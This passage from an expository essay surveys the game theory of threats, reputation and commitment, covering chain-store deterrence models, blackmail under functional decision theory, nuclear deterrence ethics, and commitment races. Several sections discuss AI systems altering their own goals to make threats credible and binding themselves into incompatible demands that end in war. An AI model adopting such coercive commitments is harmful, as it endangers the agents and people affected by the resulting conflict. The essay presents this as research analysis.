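|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 10 | 97 | 0.6 |
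| 0.5 | 1 in 1,000 | 91 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 81 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 1 in 1,000 | 35 | 5.8 |

With 1,000 challengers instead of 100, the extra 900 all stay out and the average number of fights is the same, so the share of encounters that end in harm falls as the series gets longer. In this model, the main effect of reputation is that hardly anyone tests the threat, although people often cite reputation as the reason rational agents carry out threats.

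A threat can be believed even when everybody knows that the deterrer is ordinary, if the deterrer thinks a later challenger may be unsure of this. Milgrom and Roberts describe such a case with two challengers left, in which the deterrer thinks there is an even chance that the second is unsure. Fighting the first challenger would lower the deterrer's payoff by 0.2, but it would keep an unsure second challenger out, which would raise the payoff by 1. The deterrer would gain 0.3 on average by fighting, so the first challenger stays out.

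### A limit on the number of fights

Kreps and Wilson suspected that a theorist could get almost any result by choosing the right small doubt for opponents to have about an agent. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, showed that one result holds even if opponents consider many other possibilities. In their model, a patient agent meets a series of opponents, each of which plays only once. If the opponents give any positive probability to the agent's always following the policy it would most like to commit to, then in every equilibrium the agent gets nearly as much as if it could commit to that policy.

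Wolitzky's short proof can be illustrated with a deterrer that fights every challenger that enters. A challenger enters only if it thinks the probability of a fight is at most b, so each fight multiplies the probability that observers assign to the deterrer being a committed fighter by at least 1/b. With b = 0.5, that probability at least doubles. Starting from 0.001, it can double only nine times without passing 1, so the deterrer will have to fight at most nine times, even if the series never ends. If it values the next encounter at 99 per cent of the present one and a is 2, this policy brings it an average of at least 1.74 per encounter, compared with a maximum of 2.

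The theorem limits the deterrer's payoff, not its actions, and in some equilibria the deterrer may do better by occasionally giving in. The result needs adjusting when opponents move first, because an opponent that stays out never learns what the deterrer would have done. This isn't a problem here, since any challenger that enters sees how the deterrer responds.

Milgrom and Roberts found a similar limit when challengers differ in what they could earn elsewhere. In one of their examples, a deterrer that always fights needs to fight no more than 4 times if the initial probability of a committed fighter is about one in a thousand, and no more than 14 times if it is about one in a billion. They conclude that a firm will need to carry out its threat "only rarely". The coffee market may offer an example. When Procter & Gamble brought Folger's coffee to the eastern United States, fierce price wars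 with Maxwell House broke out in several local markets. Milgrom and Roberts think these price wars may have been a main reason Procter & Gamble did not go on to New York City.

A deterrer also has to expect enough later encounters to make a fight worthwhile. In Kreps and Wilson's model with a = 2, an ordinary deterrer that values the next encounter at less than a third of the present one gives in to the first challenger. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) adds that the encounters themselves may end the series early. For example, a speculative attack on a currency might bring down the central bank that was trying to look tough.

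### Challengers that nothing deters, and observers who missed the last fight

Fights become frequent again if some challengers would enter even when certain of a fight. Milgrom and Roberts allow for challengers whose other opportunities are so poor that they prefer a price war to staying away. A deterrer may have to fight all of them to keep the rest out. Suppose it loses 1 in a fight, gets 2 when a challenger stays out, and faces one challenger in five that will enter regardless. If it fights every challenger that enters, it inflicts harm in 20 per cent of encounters for as long as the series lasts, and it averages 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4 per encounter, far more than it would get by always giving in.

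Their condition implies that a very patient deterrer with these payoffs will keep fighting as long as fewer than two-thirds of challengers are impossible to deter. Most encounters end in a fight when the share is just below two-thirds, but just above it the deterrer gives up and there are no fights. Of reputation's effects, this is the most straightforward source of regular harm, and it doesn't depend on anyone being mistaken. The harm might be avoidable if observers could tell which challengers were impossible to deter, because the deterrer could then avoid fighting them without encouraging the others.

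A deterrer may also have to prove itself again to people who did not see it fight before, and it fights most often when each audience is just large enough to make fighting worthwhile. Take the earlier example, with b = 0.5, p = 0.001 and a = 2, and suppose the deterrer has 1,000 encounters in all. If everyone sees the whole record, it fights 0.4 times on average. If the challengers form 10 separate groups of 100 and each group sees only its own encounters, the average is about 4 fights. With 100 groups of 10, it rises to 41. With 200 groups of 5, it falls to 5, because impressing so small a group is hardly worth a fight and the deterrer nearly always gives in.

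Observers can also forget. Wolitzky describes a model by Liu and Skrzypacz in which each opponent sees only the recent past. A long-lived player with a clean recent record exploits its opponents' trust, loses it, slowly wins it back and exploits it again. The model is about trust rather than threats, but it shows that a reputation can be lost and rebuilt endlessly when memories are short.

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson showed in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (2003) that a long-lived player cannot keep a reputation for ever if its opponents see only unreliable signs of what it did and the conduct it is known for is not in its immediate interest. Suppose observers are 99 per cent sure that a deterrer is a committed fighter. A report that it gave in appears 20 per cent of the time when it fought and 80 per cent of the time when it did not. Even if observers expect an ordinary,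 uncommitted deterrer always to give in, one such report lowers their confidence only to 96 per cent. An ordinary deterrer can therefore avoid an occasional fight with little harm to its reputation. But it has the same reason to do so again later, and after enough bad reports the observers work out that it is ordinary.

This alone does not make executed threats more common. A deterrer that everyone knows to be ordinary has no reputation to defend, so in a chain-store setting it would probably stop fighting. Cripps and colleagues think that a reputation lasts only if something renews doubt about the deterrer. A new government or chief executive would do so. According to Wolitzky, later work found that even a small constant chance of such a replacement preserves the value of a reputation indefinitely. Each replacement also gives challengers a new reason to find out whether the deterrer will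 carry out its threats.

### When both sides have a reputation to protect

A challenger that meets the same deterrer repeatedly can gain by seeming stubborn, unlike the challengers so far, which each played only once. Kreps and Wilson therefore let each side be unsure whether the other is committed. A committed challenger always enters, even if the deterrer is certain to fight.

In the version they solve exactly, the two sides can fight continuously over a fixed period. At the start, one side may give in at once. If it doesn't, they fight, and at every moment each ordinary side gives in with a small probability, just large enough to repay the other for going on. The longer the fight lasts, the more likely each side looks to be committed. If the challenger gives in it stays out from then on, and if the deterrer gives in it never fights again. With b = 0.5 and a = 2, their formulas give these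 results:

| Chance that the deterrer is committed | Chance that the challenger is committed | Chance that they fight | Average share of the period spent fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 10% | 32% | 13% |
| 1% | 10% | 100% | 40% |
| 1% | 50% | 4% | 2% |

When only the deterrer might be committed, the challenger stays out. When the challenger also has a 10 per cent chance of being committed, a fight is certain and takes up two-fifths of the period on average, even though both sides are probably ordinary and would have been better off without it. Raising that chance to 50 per cent almost ends the fighting, because an ordinary deterrer then usually gives in at once. Fighting is worst when neither side has enough of an advantage to make the other give in at the start.

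Bargainers can build the same kind of reputation by refusing to change their demands. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, add to a standard bargaining model a chance that either side is irrational and will never move from its opening position. Rational bargainers then have a reason to look inflexible too, and Levin (2006), in notes also called *Bargaining and Reputation*, compares the result to a war of attrition. The model has only one equilibrium, and if the two sides can make offers often enough the exact rules of bargaining do not matter. It therefore avoids the problem of fully informed agents with many possible settlements and no way to choose among them. The price is delay, which is harmful if the two sides are hurting each other while they wait. (People in a laboratory version by Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, did imitate inflexible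 bargainers.)

However, the delay disappears as the chance of irrational bargainers goes to zero. In the second, third and fourth rows of the table, fighting likewise becomes rare as both chances shrink together. Reputation should therefore cause little harm between highly rational agents if each is almost sure that the other will do whatever is best for it from now on. But if agents can commit themselves to inflexible policies, an opponent has good reason to take seriously the possibility that they have done so.

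Ramos-Mercado, in *Reasons for Peace*, applies the bargaining model to wars. Both sides know exactly how strong each is, but each thinks the other may be unwilling to share anything, out of ethnic hatred or a desire for revenge. In equilibrium, the weaker side either gives in at the start or fights, despite great harm to itself, to persuade the stronger side that it will never give in. This could explain why weak states and armed groups fight opponents they know are much stronger, as North Vietnam and the Taliban fought the United States. Hidden information about strength explains such wars poorly. Ramos-Mercado estimates that in about a quarter of wars, one side has ten times the other's military capacity.

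His model also implies that peacemakers who pause the fighting can delay a settlement, because pauses make holding out less harmful and both sides then concede more slowly. He finds that pauses in major battles are associated with more fighting afterwards. He recognises that pauses may simply be more common in wars that were going to be long, and he tries to allow for this with data on population and industry, which the fighting itself should not affect.

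Fighting may also fail to persuade a target that expects to meet the deterrer again. Levine and Fudenberg's limit relies on opponents that play once and so care only about what the deterrer will do to them now. As Wolitzky explains, a long-lived target may suspect that the deterrer fights only until the target complies and will then treat it even worse. This is Schelling's problem of assurances again, and more fighting can't solve it because every fight happens before the target complies.

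### Whether states acquire reputations for resolve

All these models assume that observers learn about an agent from its past actions. Governments often say they must stand firm in one dispute so that others will believe them in the next, but political scientists disagree about whether foreign leaders judge threats by past behavior.

Jonathan Mercer's *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) gave a psychological reason to doubt that backing down makes a state look weak to its adversaries. People tend to attribute conduct they dislike to the other party's character and conduct they welcome to circumstances. An adversary welcomes a state's retreat, and so attributes it to the situation. On this view, a state can gain a reputation for resolve among its adversaries by standing firm but will rarely get one for weakness by backing down, so a state that fights to avoid looking weak to them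 usually gains nothing. Mercer supported the argument with evidence from diplomatic crises before the First World War.

Daryl Press argued in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) that leaders in a crisis judge a threat by the other side's present power and how much it has at stake. Between 1958 and 1961, for example, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines over West Berlin and let them pass, but Western leaders took his threats more seriously as Soviet nuclear forces grew. If past retreats counted for much, his threats should have become less believable.

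In *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo argued that critics had looked at decisions made during crises, whereas a reputation may have most of its effect earlier, by discouraging challenges. A study of crises leaves out every challenge that a reputation prevented. Past conduct may also shape what leaders believe about another state's interests, so leaders who talked about interests could still have been taking the past into account. In the paper's statistical analysis of disputes between states, past behaviour was closely connected with later challenges, and states that had backed down were more likely to face new ones. The effect extended beyond the circumstances of the original dispute.

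That is stronger evidence than a handful of crises can provide, but it does not fully isolate the effect of reputation. A state may back down because of a lasting weakness that its rivals can see, in which case they would have challenged it anyway. Experiments can avoid this problem by changing only what people are told. Joshua Kertzer, Jonathan Renshon and Yarhi-Milo did this in *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?* (2021), and found that members of the public relied heavily on past actions, along with military capabilities, stakes and current signals. Leaders with access to intelligence may give the past less weight than ordinary citizens.

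Together, the later studies make it hard to deny that past conduct affects whether a threat is believed, though Press's cases suggest that a change in power can matter more. A government that fights for its reputation may therefore gain some credibility, but it can easily lose more than it gains if its rivals judge its threats mainly by its military strength.

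## The case for refusing all threats, and what happens when both sides commit

An agent that fights to protect its reputation expects later opponents to give in once they believe it will fight. That reputation is useless against an opponent that would never give in. Some decision theorists think an ideal agent would never give in to threats, because other agents could work out how it reasons, see that threats would not work, and leave it alone.

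### Refusing blackmail that has already arrived

The best-known version of this argument is in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). A blackmailer has information that, if published, would ruin both her and her victim, costing each of them $1,000,000. She has written a program that, once started, will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within a day. She can't stop the program herself. Since she doesn't want to be ruined, she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay, and her predictions are always right.

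Under causal decision theory, the standard view, an agent should choose the act with the best effects from now on. When the blackmail letter arrives, the program is already running. Paying would cost the agent $1,000 and refusing would cost $1,000,000, so the agent pays. The blackmailer sent the letter because she foresaw this.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the victim should refuse. The blackmailer predicted the victim's choice by working out how the victim reasons, so the prediction and the choice depend on the same reasoning. The victim should therefore choose as if its decision also determined her prediction. If its reasoning leads to payment, she starts the program and the victim loses $1,000, but if it leads to refusal, she never starts the program. Updateless decision theory, a closely related approach, also supports refusing, because it has the agent follow the policy that would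 have looked best before the agent learned its situation.

The argument still works if the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose she wrongly expects payment from 0.09 per cent of the victims who would refuse. A policy of refusing then costs 0.0009 × 1,000,000 = $900 on average, which is less than the $1,000 that a victim who pays always loses. The victim should refuse even after receiving the letter, when it knows that she has made a mistake and that it will lose $1,000,000 by refusing. If her error rate were above 0.1 per cent, paying would cost less on average. Functional decision theory therefore supports refusal only when refusal prevents enough threats.

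In a remark quoted in *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025), Yudkowsky says that a rational agent should do at least as well as a rock, unless somebody is willing to accept a loss to punish the agent for the way it makes decisions. Nobody threatens a rock, because a rock can't respond. An agent gains from being able to respond to offers of trade but, in Yudkowsky's view, not from being able to respond to threats.

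Many philosophers are unconvinced. Wolfgang Schwarz published his referee's report on the paper in *On Functional Decision Theory*, where he explains why he thinks the theory is wrong. An obvious objection is that once the letter has arrived, the victim can no longer choose not to be blackmailed. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that agents who reason this way attract blackmail, and would pay to bind themselves in advance to refuse. But they acknowledge that their theory requires an agent to know what else would be different if its reasoning had led to another choice, and that they have no general method for working this out.

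Refusal makes sense only against some threats. A landlord who warns a tenant about eviction may prefer an empty flat to a tenant who doesn't pay. He would then evict anyone who kept withholding rent, and a tenant who ignored the warning on principle would just lose the flat. The argument for refusal applies to harm that the threatener would have no reason to prepare unless it expected the target to give in. Agents may disagree about which threats meet this condition, and a threatener has reason to pretend that it would do the harm anyway.

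### Whether to carry out a threat that has failed

During the Cold War, philosophers debated a similar question from the threatener's side. In Gregory Kavka's *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), a nation can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate, and the threat will work only if the nation intends to carry it out. His later book, *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, explains that a bluff isn't enough because the rival would probably learn of it through leaks or spies. But if the attack came anyway, the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. Kroon's *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* (1996) considers the case in which retaliation would also be irrational, for example because it would lower the nation's own chances of survival.

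Suppose the nation would lose 100 units of welfare in an attack and another 50 by retaliating. Without a threat, the chance of an attack is 50 per cent, so the nation loses 50 on average. With a sincere threat, the chance is 5 per cent and the average loss is 0.05 × 150 = 7.5. The nation does much better by intending to retaliate, but if the attack comes, retaliating only adds to its losses.

Kavka concluded that forming such an intention can be right, but that a rational and morally good agent cannot form it, because the agent knows there would be no good reason to act on it. Only an agent with some defect of reason or character could make the threat sincerely.

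David Gauthier disagreed, arguing in a 1984 paper that if it is rational to adopt a policy of retaliation, it is also rational to follow it when deterrence fails. In the example, the nation accepted a 5 per cent chance of losing 150 to avoid a much larger chance of losing 100. If deterrence fails, the nation has been unlucky, but on Gauthier's view it has no new reason to abandon the policy. In *Nuclear Intentions* (1985), Dworkin similarly held that if a threat is morally legitimate, carrying it out needs no separate moral justification. Brams and Kilgour thought Gauthier's calculation made sense only if the nation had bound itself in advance to retaliate.

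David Lewis replied in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984) that it may be right to form the intention and wrong to fulfil it. In the example, all the benefit comes from having the intention rather than from retaliating. Lewis thought that someone who formed such an intention would be a strange mixture of good and evil, and of the rational and the irrational. According to Kroon, Lewis also doubted that real deterrers had ever had such intentions, and thought it slandered them to suggest so. Kroon himself argues that a fully rational agent could form the intention even though carrying it out would be irrational.

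Gauthier later changed his mind. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he asked whether following a plan leaves an agent better off than if it had never adopted the plan. Returning a favour as promised usually passes this test, because the agent has already received the favour, but carrying out a failed threat does not. A nation that retaliates loses 150, but it would have lost at most 100 if it had never made the threat. Gauthier concluded that it would not be rational to carry out an apocalyptic threat, and that a rational agent can't intend to do what it believes it will have no reason to do.

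The blackmailed victim fails Gauthier's later test too. By refusing after the letter has arrived, it loses $1,000,000, whereas without a policy of refusal it would have lost only $1,000. Anyone who defends refusal on the grounds that an agent should stick to a good policy will therefore find it hard to reject the same defence of retaliation. Agents that can bind themselves in advance, for example by handing the decision to a machine, can refuse or retaliate without settling the philosophical question.

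### Why the argument also supports firm threats

Now suppose the target predicts what the threatener will do. The threatener demands $1,000 and always carries out its threat if the target refuses, at a cost to itself of $1,000,000. Targets that foresee this pay the $1,000. If one target in 2,000 refuses by mistake, the threatener loses an average of $500 per target from carrying out threats but collects almost $1,000 per target in payments. The policy remains profitable until about 0.1 per cent of targets refuse, the same error rate at which refusing stopped being worthwhile for the victim. When a target refuses, the threatener has the same reason to carry out the threat as the victim had to refuse after receiving the letter.

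*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an advanced AI system that can change its own goals and let others see the change. It could make its threats credible by adopting a strong aversion to going back on its word, and protect itself from blackmail by adopting a strong aversion to giving in. Either change works only if other agents respond to it.

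The case for refusing all threats assumes that threateners will respond to the refusal. Anthony DiGiovanni questions this assumption in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023). An agent that refuses all threats ignores the other side's commitments because taking them into account would make it exploitable. It hopes that the other side will notice its refusal and choose a policy accordingly. But the other side may ignore its opponent's commitments for the same reason. Two updateless agents that do this end up playing Chicken without being able to see each other's choices.

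If ideal agents reasoned so alike that each could treat its own choice as settling the other's, neither would make an aggressive demand, because both would then make it and both would suffer. DiGiovanni replies that two agents can accept the same decision theory and still reason differently in practice. They may model the situation differently, start with different beliefs about what other agents are like, or notice different evidence. Better reasoning need not remove these differences, because the best way to bargain depends on whom an agent expects to meet. Even so, DiGiovanni thinks very capable agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, partly because more agents will accept fair demands than unfair ones.

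### When both sides demand 70

Two agents make incompatible commitments when they bind themselves to policies that cannot both be satisfied. Suppose two agents are sharing 100, and each commits, without seeing the other's choice, either to insist on 70 or to settle for less. If only one insists, it gets 70 and the other gets 30. If neither insists, each gets 50. If both insist, their commitments are incompatible, so they lose the 100 and each suffers a harm of H.

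As in Slantchev's crisis game, there are two equilibria in which one agent insists, the other yields and nobody is harmed, and a third in which each agent insists with some probability p. In the third, insisting and yielding must be equally good on average:

70(1 − p) − pH = 50(1 − p) + 30p.

This gives

p = 20/(50 + H),

and both agents insist with probability p².

| Harm to each from a clash (H) | Chance that each insists | Chance of a clash | Average result for each |
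|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 16% | 42 |
| 100 | 13% | 1.8% | 47.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.9% | 0.04% | 49.6 |

In this equilibrium, a more harmful clash is also much less likely. A binding coin toss, like the one in Kalai and colleagues' fighting game, would avoid clashes altogether and give each agent an average of 50.

Clashes can be much more common if the agents are not in equilibrium. Suppose that H is 1,000 and each agent is 99 per cent sure that the other will yield. To each agent, insisting then seems to be worth 0.99 × 70 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 59.3 and yielding only 49.8, so both insist and they clash. If only one agent in ten were this confident and all the others yielded, 1 per cent of encounters would end in a clash, more than 25 times the rate in the mixed equilibrium. When two confident agents clash, each has chosen the best policy given its beliefs, but at least one has misjudged the other.

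If every agent asked for 50 and never accepted less, demanding 70 would always lead to a clash, so nobody would gain by it and nobody would be harmed. This is the strongest point in favour of refusing unfair demands. But refusing can do much worse than yielding if even a few agents have already committed themselves to demanding 70. If H is 1,000 and one agent in a hundred demands 70 whatever happens, an agent that refuses averages 0.99 × 50 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 39.5, while one that yields averages 49.8.

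But yielding might encourage more agents to demand 70. An agent that always yields would do worse than one that refuses if more than about 52 per cent of the agents it met demanded 70. Whether refusing is worthwhile therefore depends on how many agents it would deter, and it can't deter those that committed to their demand before they knew they would be refused.

Economists studied such clashes long before the dispute about functional decision theory. In *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982), Vincent Crawford developed Schelling's idea that bargainers compete to commit themselves. In Crawford's model, each side tries to commit itself to a demand before it knows how damaging it will be to back down. Often only one side finds backing down too damaging, and the other gives way. Sometimes both do, and they fail to agree even though both would have preferred a deal. Each side was rational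 to take this risk, because it could have been the only one whose commitment held.

Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a more pessimistic result in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (2008). In their model, attempting to commit slightly reduces a side's payoff, and each attempt succeeds with probability q < 1. Both sides try to claim everything, and negotiations fail if both attempts succeed, which happens with probability q². A quarter of negotiations therefore fail if each attempt succeeds half the time, and 81 per cent fail if each succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Both sides make the attempt because a side whose rival has successfully claimed everything gets nothing whether it gives in or not. It therefore loses almost nothing by trying, and it wins everything if its own attempt succeeds and its rival's fails.

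This reasoning depends on disagreement being no worse than giving in. Suppose that the two sides are sharing 100 and a clash also inflicts a harm of H on each. If one side is trying to claim everything, the other gains by doing the same only if

qH < 50(1 − q).

This fails once H exceeds 50 if attempts succeed half the time, and once H exceeds about 5.6 if they succeed 90 per cent of the time. The result therefore explains failed negotiations better than it explains why agents would bring disaster on themselves.

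Clashes can also happen when one side sees the other's demand only imperfectly. Wolitzky (2022), in *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, analyses a claimant that takes some share of a resource and a responder that either accepts the claim or contests it. Each knows the other's preferences, but the responder sees only a noisy signal of how much the claimant took. Conflict then occurs with positive probability, and it is more likely when the signal is noisier.

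### Commitment races

If one agent can see that another has already committed to 70, its best response is to take 30. Each therefore wants to commit first. Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019) that this can push agents to make binding commitments before they have thought them through.

The race may not depend on who commits first in time because, as Kokotajlo points out, an agent can predict another's commitment before the other makes it. Knowing more about an opponent can then leave an agent worse off, because it may discover a commitment that it would be better to yield to. An agent may therefore prefer to commit while it still knows little.

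In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each think about bargaining for a while and then bind themselves to punish bullies severely, but they define bullying differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war.

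These two standards can differ considerably. Suppose A and B are sharing 100 units, and B has no use for more than 50 of them. The Nash solution gives each side 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the units in proportion to the most each side could have got, which is 100 for A and 50 for B, so A receives about 67 and B about 33. If A insists on 67 and B insists on 50, each will regard the other as a bully, although both are asking only for what a respectable theory of fairness would give them.

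One objection is that agents clever enough to make such commitments would see the danger. Kokotajlo replies that they would all gain from thinking longer before committing, but each has a reason to commit before the others. Another objection is that brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare in human society. But people usually can't bind themselves at will, while an AI system might do so by altering its own code. Kokotajlo argues that the stakes justify much more effort to prevent disastrous commitments, without claiming that they are the most likely outcome.

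Yudkowsky answers that winning such a race helps only if somebody gives in to the winner. Agents would have no reason to hurry if they expected their opponents never to reward a commitment merely for coming first. As with refusal in general, agents that expect more compliant opponents would still have a reason to hurry. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposes instead that each agent avoid predicting the other until it has made its own commitment, but the post now opens with an author's note reporting a potentially fatal flaw in the argument.

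### Commitments that leave room for the other side

Agents might avoid clashes by making their commitments depend on each other's. Kalai and colleagues' matching devices do this, and *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) develops a version for computer programs that can read each other's code. Each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Small differences in how the programs are written do not prevent cooperation.

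This works well when both sides know which outcome they are trying to reach, but less well when they disagree about how to share the gains. Each agent may commit to taking 60 if the other is committed to accepting 40, in which case neither condition is met. An agent could also promise to yield whenever the other side is firmly committed to more, but this would give the other side a reason to commit to more. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) treats credible commitments both as a new way for AI systems to cooperate and as a way for them to lock in incompatible demands.

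Conditional commitments could still prevent some mistakes. An agent might bind itself to do whatever it would have chosen after more thought, ignoring only information that would weaken its bargaining position. DiGiovanni accepts that this would help an agent that had overlooked a fair solution. But the other side's demand is information of this kind, so two such agents would ignore each other's demands and could still clash.

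Another of Yudkowsky's ideas is to let unfair demands fail only some of the time. In the example of sharing 100, suppose that an agent thinks an even split is fair and the other side demands 70. If the agent refuses with probability r, the other side gets 70(1 − r) − rH on average. This is less than 50 if

r > 20/(70 + H).

The agent has to refuse about 29 per cent of the time when H is zero, but only about 1.9 per cent of the time when H is 1,000. At these rates, demanding 70 no longer benefits the person making the demand, yet an agent that meets someone who demands it anyway will usually get 30 and avoid the harm.

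How often a target must refuse in order to make blackmail unprofitable depends on what the harm costs the threatener. The blackmailer in Yudkowsky and Soares's example would lose $1,000,000 by publishing, so her target could pay up to 99.9 per cent of the time without making the blackmail profitable. If publishing cost her $10, the target would have to refuse more than 99 per cent of the time. Refusing only as often as necessary therefore saves a target little when the threatener loses little by carrying out the threat.

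Some clashes would remain even if both sides wanted to be fair. Suppose each believes it deserves 55. If one demands 55, the other thinks 45 would have been fair. With H at 1,000, it must refuse about 1 per cent of the time to make the demand unprofitable. Each refusal harms both sides, although neither was trying to exploit the other.

The two sides could instead settle on a worse deal that avoids the harm. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), Yudkowsky suggests accepting an unfair bargain only if the other side also gets less than its fair share. If each side thinks it deserves 55 and the other deserves 45, they could take 44 each and leave 12 unclaimed. Each gives up something to reach a deal, but neither gains from claiming to deserve more. *Cooperative Oracles* formalizes this idea by giving each agent a set of outcomes in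 which it doesn't consider itself exploited.

In the discussion below Yudkowsky's post, one reader proposed giving each side exactly what the other thinks it deserves, which would be 45 each here. This wastes less, but each side's idea of fairness would affect only the other's share, so an agent could threaten to lower the other's share without losing anything itself.

DiGiovanni points out that an agent may not want to join such a scheme. Suppose one agent is confident its opponent will back down to avoid a disastrous clash. If both joined the scheme, the opponent would no longer fear disaster and might demand more, so the confident agent stays out. The opponent could promise not to raise its demand, but checking this promise requires knowing what it would have demanded without the scheme. Safe Pareto improvements are changes to how agents settle a conflict that leave none of them worse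 off, however they would have bargained. They would require a credible promise of the same kind.

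## Whether proof, binding agreements or harmless substitutes could prevent executed threats

Two agents that can't check each other's claims or rely on each other's promises may end up in a conflict that neither wanted. They might avoid many such conflicts if they could read each other's reasoning, bind themselves by changing their own code, or alter what they care about. Much of the disagreement about very capable agents is over how much conflict these abilities would prevent.

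### Which causes each remedy reaches

*When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) lists the ways in which rational AI systems could come into conflict. Some can occur in equilibrium, when every agent is doing the best it can against the others. The agents may have private information that they can't or won't reveal, be unable to make binding promises, or value conflict for its own sake. Conflict can also occur out of equilibrium through miscoordination, when at least one agent would have acted differently if it had known what the other would do. Incompatible commitments usually arise this way, although agents that randomise can also make them in equilibrium, as in Slantchev's crisis game.

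Clifton and colleagues think that agents could avoid some of these conflicts if they were good enough at revealing information and making commitments. But these abilities alone would not prevent miscoordination or stop an agent that wants to do harm. Harmless substitutes make the result of a conflict less damaging without removing its cause.

| Cause of harm | Proof | Binding agreements | Harmless substitutes |
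|---|---|---|---|
| Private information | Can remove it, if revealing it is worthwhile | Can make revealing it safe | Can limit the harm |
| Promises that one side would break | No effect | Can make them reliable | Can limit the harm, if both sides honour the result |
| Incompatible commitments | Can help, if it comes early enough | Can help, if both sides accept the same plan | Can limit the harm |
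| A wish to see the other side suffer | No effect | Can help only if the agent wants something else more | No effect |

Proof would also help when a deterrer sees only a noisy signal of what a target did. Without proof, the deterrer punishes some targets that complied. If compliant targets could prove their compliance, the deterrer would have no reason to punish them, and it could identify defiant targets by their lack of proof.

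### Why agents might reveal everything, and why they might not

In Fearon's model, a deterrer's announcements make no difference because every deterrer would make the same one. Evidence that the other side can check is different, since only a resolute deterrer can prove that it is resolute. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that the ability to prove a secret can be enough to bring it into the open, a process economists call unraveling.

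Suppose that A and B are again dividing $100. Fighting is worth $30 to A, and it is worth $0, $10, $20 or $30 to B, with equal probability. Only B knows its own figure, but B can prove it. If A knows the figure, the two sides split the gains from avoiding a fight equally, which gives B $35, $40, $45 or $50. If B proves nothing, it gets the average of these amounts for the kinds of B that might have stayed silent.

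If every kind of B stayed silent, each would get $42.50. The two toughest would do better to prove their strength and get $45 or $50. Once they do, A knows that a silent B is one of the two weakest and gives it only $37.50. The tougher of these two then gains by proving its strength to get $40. Only the weakest B stays silent, so A always knows which kind it is facing and never has to gamble on how much B will accept.

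*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) reviews several reasons why this may fail. If A isn't sure that B has any evidence to show, a tough B without evidence looks the same as a weak B that is hiding it. Producing evidence may also be expensive. If it cost $3 in the example, the second-weakest B would end up with $37 by proving its strength and $37.50 by staying silent, so it would stay silent and A could no longer tell it from the weakest.

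For proof to prevent a fight, B must also gain from providing it. Take the earlier case in which A makes a single final offer, a vulnerable B settles for $10 and a tough B settles for $30. If one B in four is tough, A offers $10 and fights the tough ones. If a tough B proved its strength, A would offer $30, the same amount B expects from fighting. Settling would save the $40 that fighting destroys, but A would keep all of it. Since B gains nothing, even a slight cost or risk is enough to make it withhold proof and carry out its threat instead.

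A could promise $35 to any B that proves it is tough. A would then average 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 65 = $83.75, compared with $75 if it makes the low offer and fights. But once A has seen the proof, it knows $30 will be enough. B won't believe the promise unless A can bind itself beforehand, and this commitment problem keeps B's toughness secret.

Evidence of strength may also reveal a weakness. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's main example, inspectors assessing a country's army also learn where it is vulnerable. Suppose B has a weak point in one of two places. A would gain $5 by attacking the right place, which would cost B $15, but would lose $10 by attacking the wrong one, so A attacks only if it knows which is right. A tough B that let the inspectors in would get $30 from the settlement and then lose $15 to the attack, leaving it with $15. It does better to keep them out and fight for an expected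 $30.

### Revealing secrets on condition

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution lets agents reveal private information only to others that have committed to using it as agreed. Each agent delegates its choices to a device, as in Kalai and colleagues' result for agents without private information. The device reads the other agents' devices before it reveals or does anything. If they are all the agreed devices, it reveals its owner's private information and carries out the agreed plan.

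If one agent chooses a different device, the others share their secrets with each other but not with that agent, and then punish it. They have to withhold their secrets because some punishments work only on an agent that doesn't know them.

In the example, the agreed plan might give a tough B $35 and a vulnerable B $15, and bind A to leave the weak point alone. A then averages 0.75 × 85 + 0.25 × 65 = $80. Everyone does better than before, and nobody fights. A vulnerable B would like to pretend to be tough to collect $35, but it can't because its device can hide secrets but can't falsify them.

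In Baliga and Sjöström's example, any procedure that guaranteed peace had to pay weak and tough Norths the same, which made it too expensive for South. If North could prove that it was tough, South could instead pay 16 to tough Norths and nothing to weak ones. South would then keep 56.8 on average, compared with 51 if it paid nobody and sometimes had to fight.

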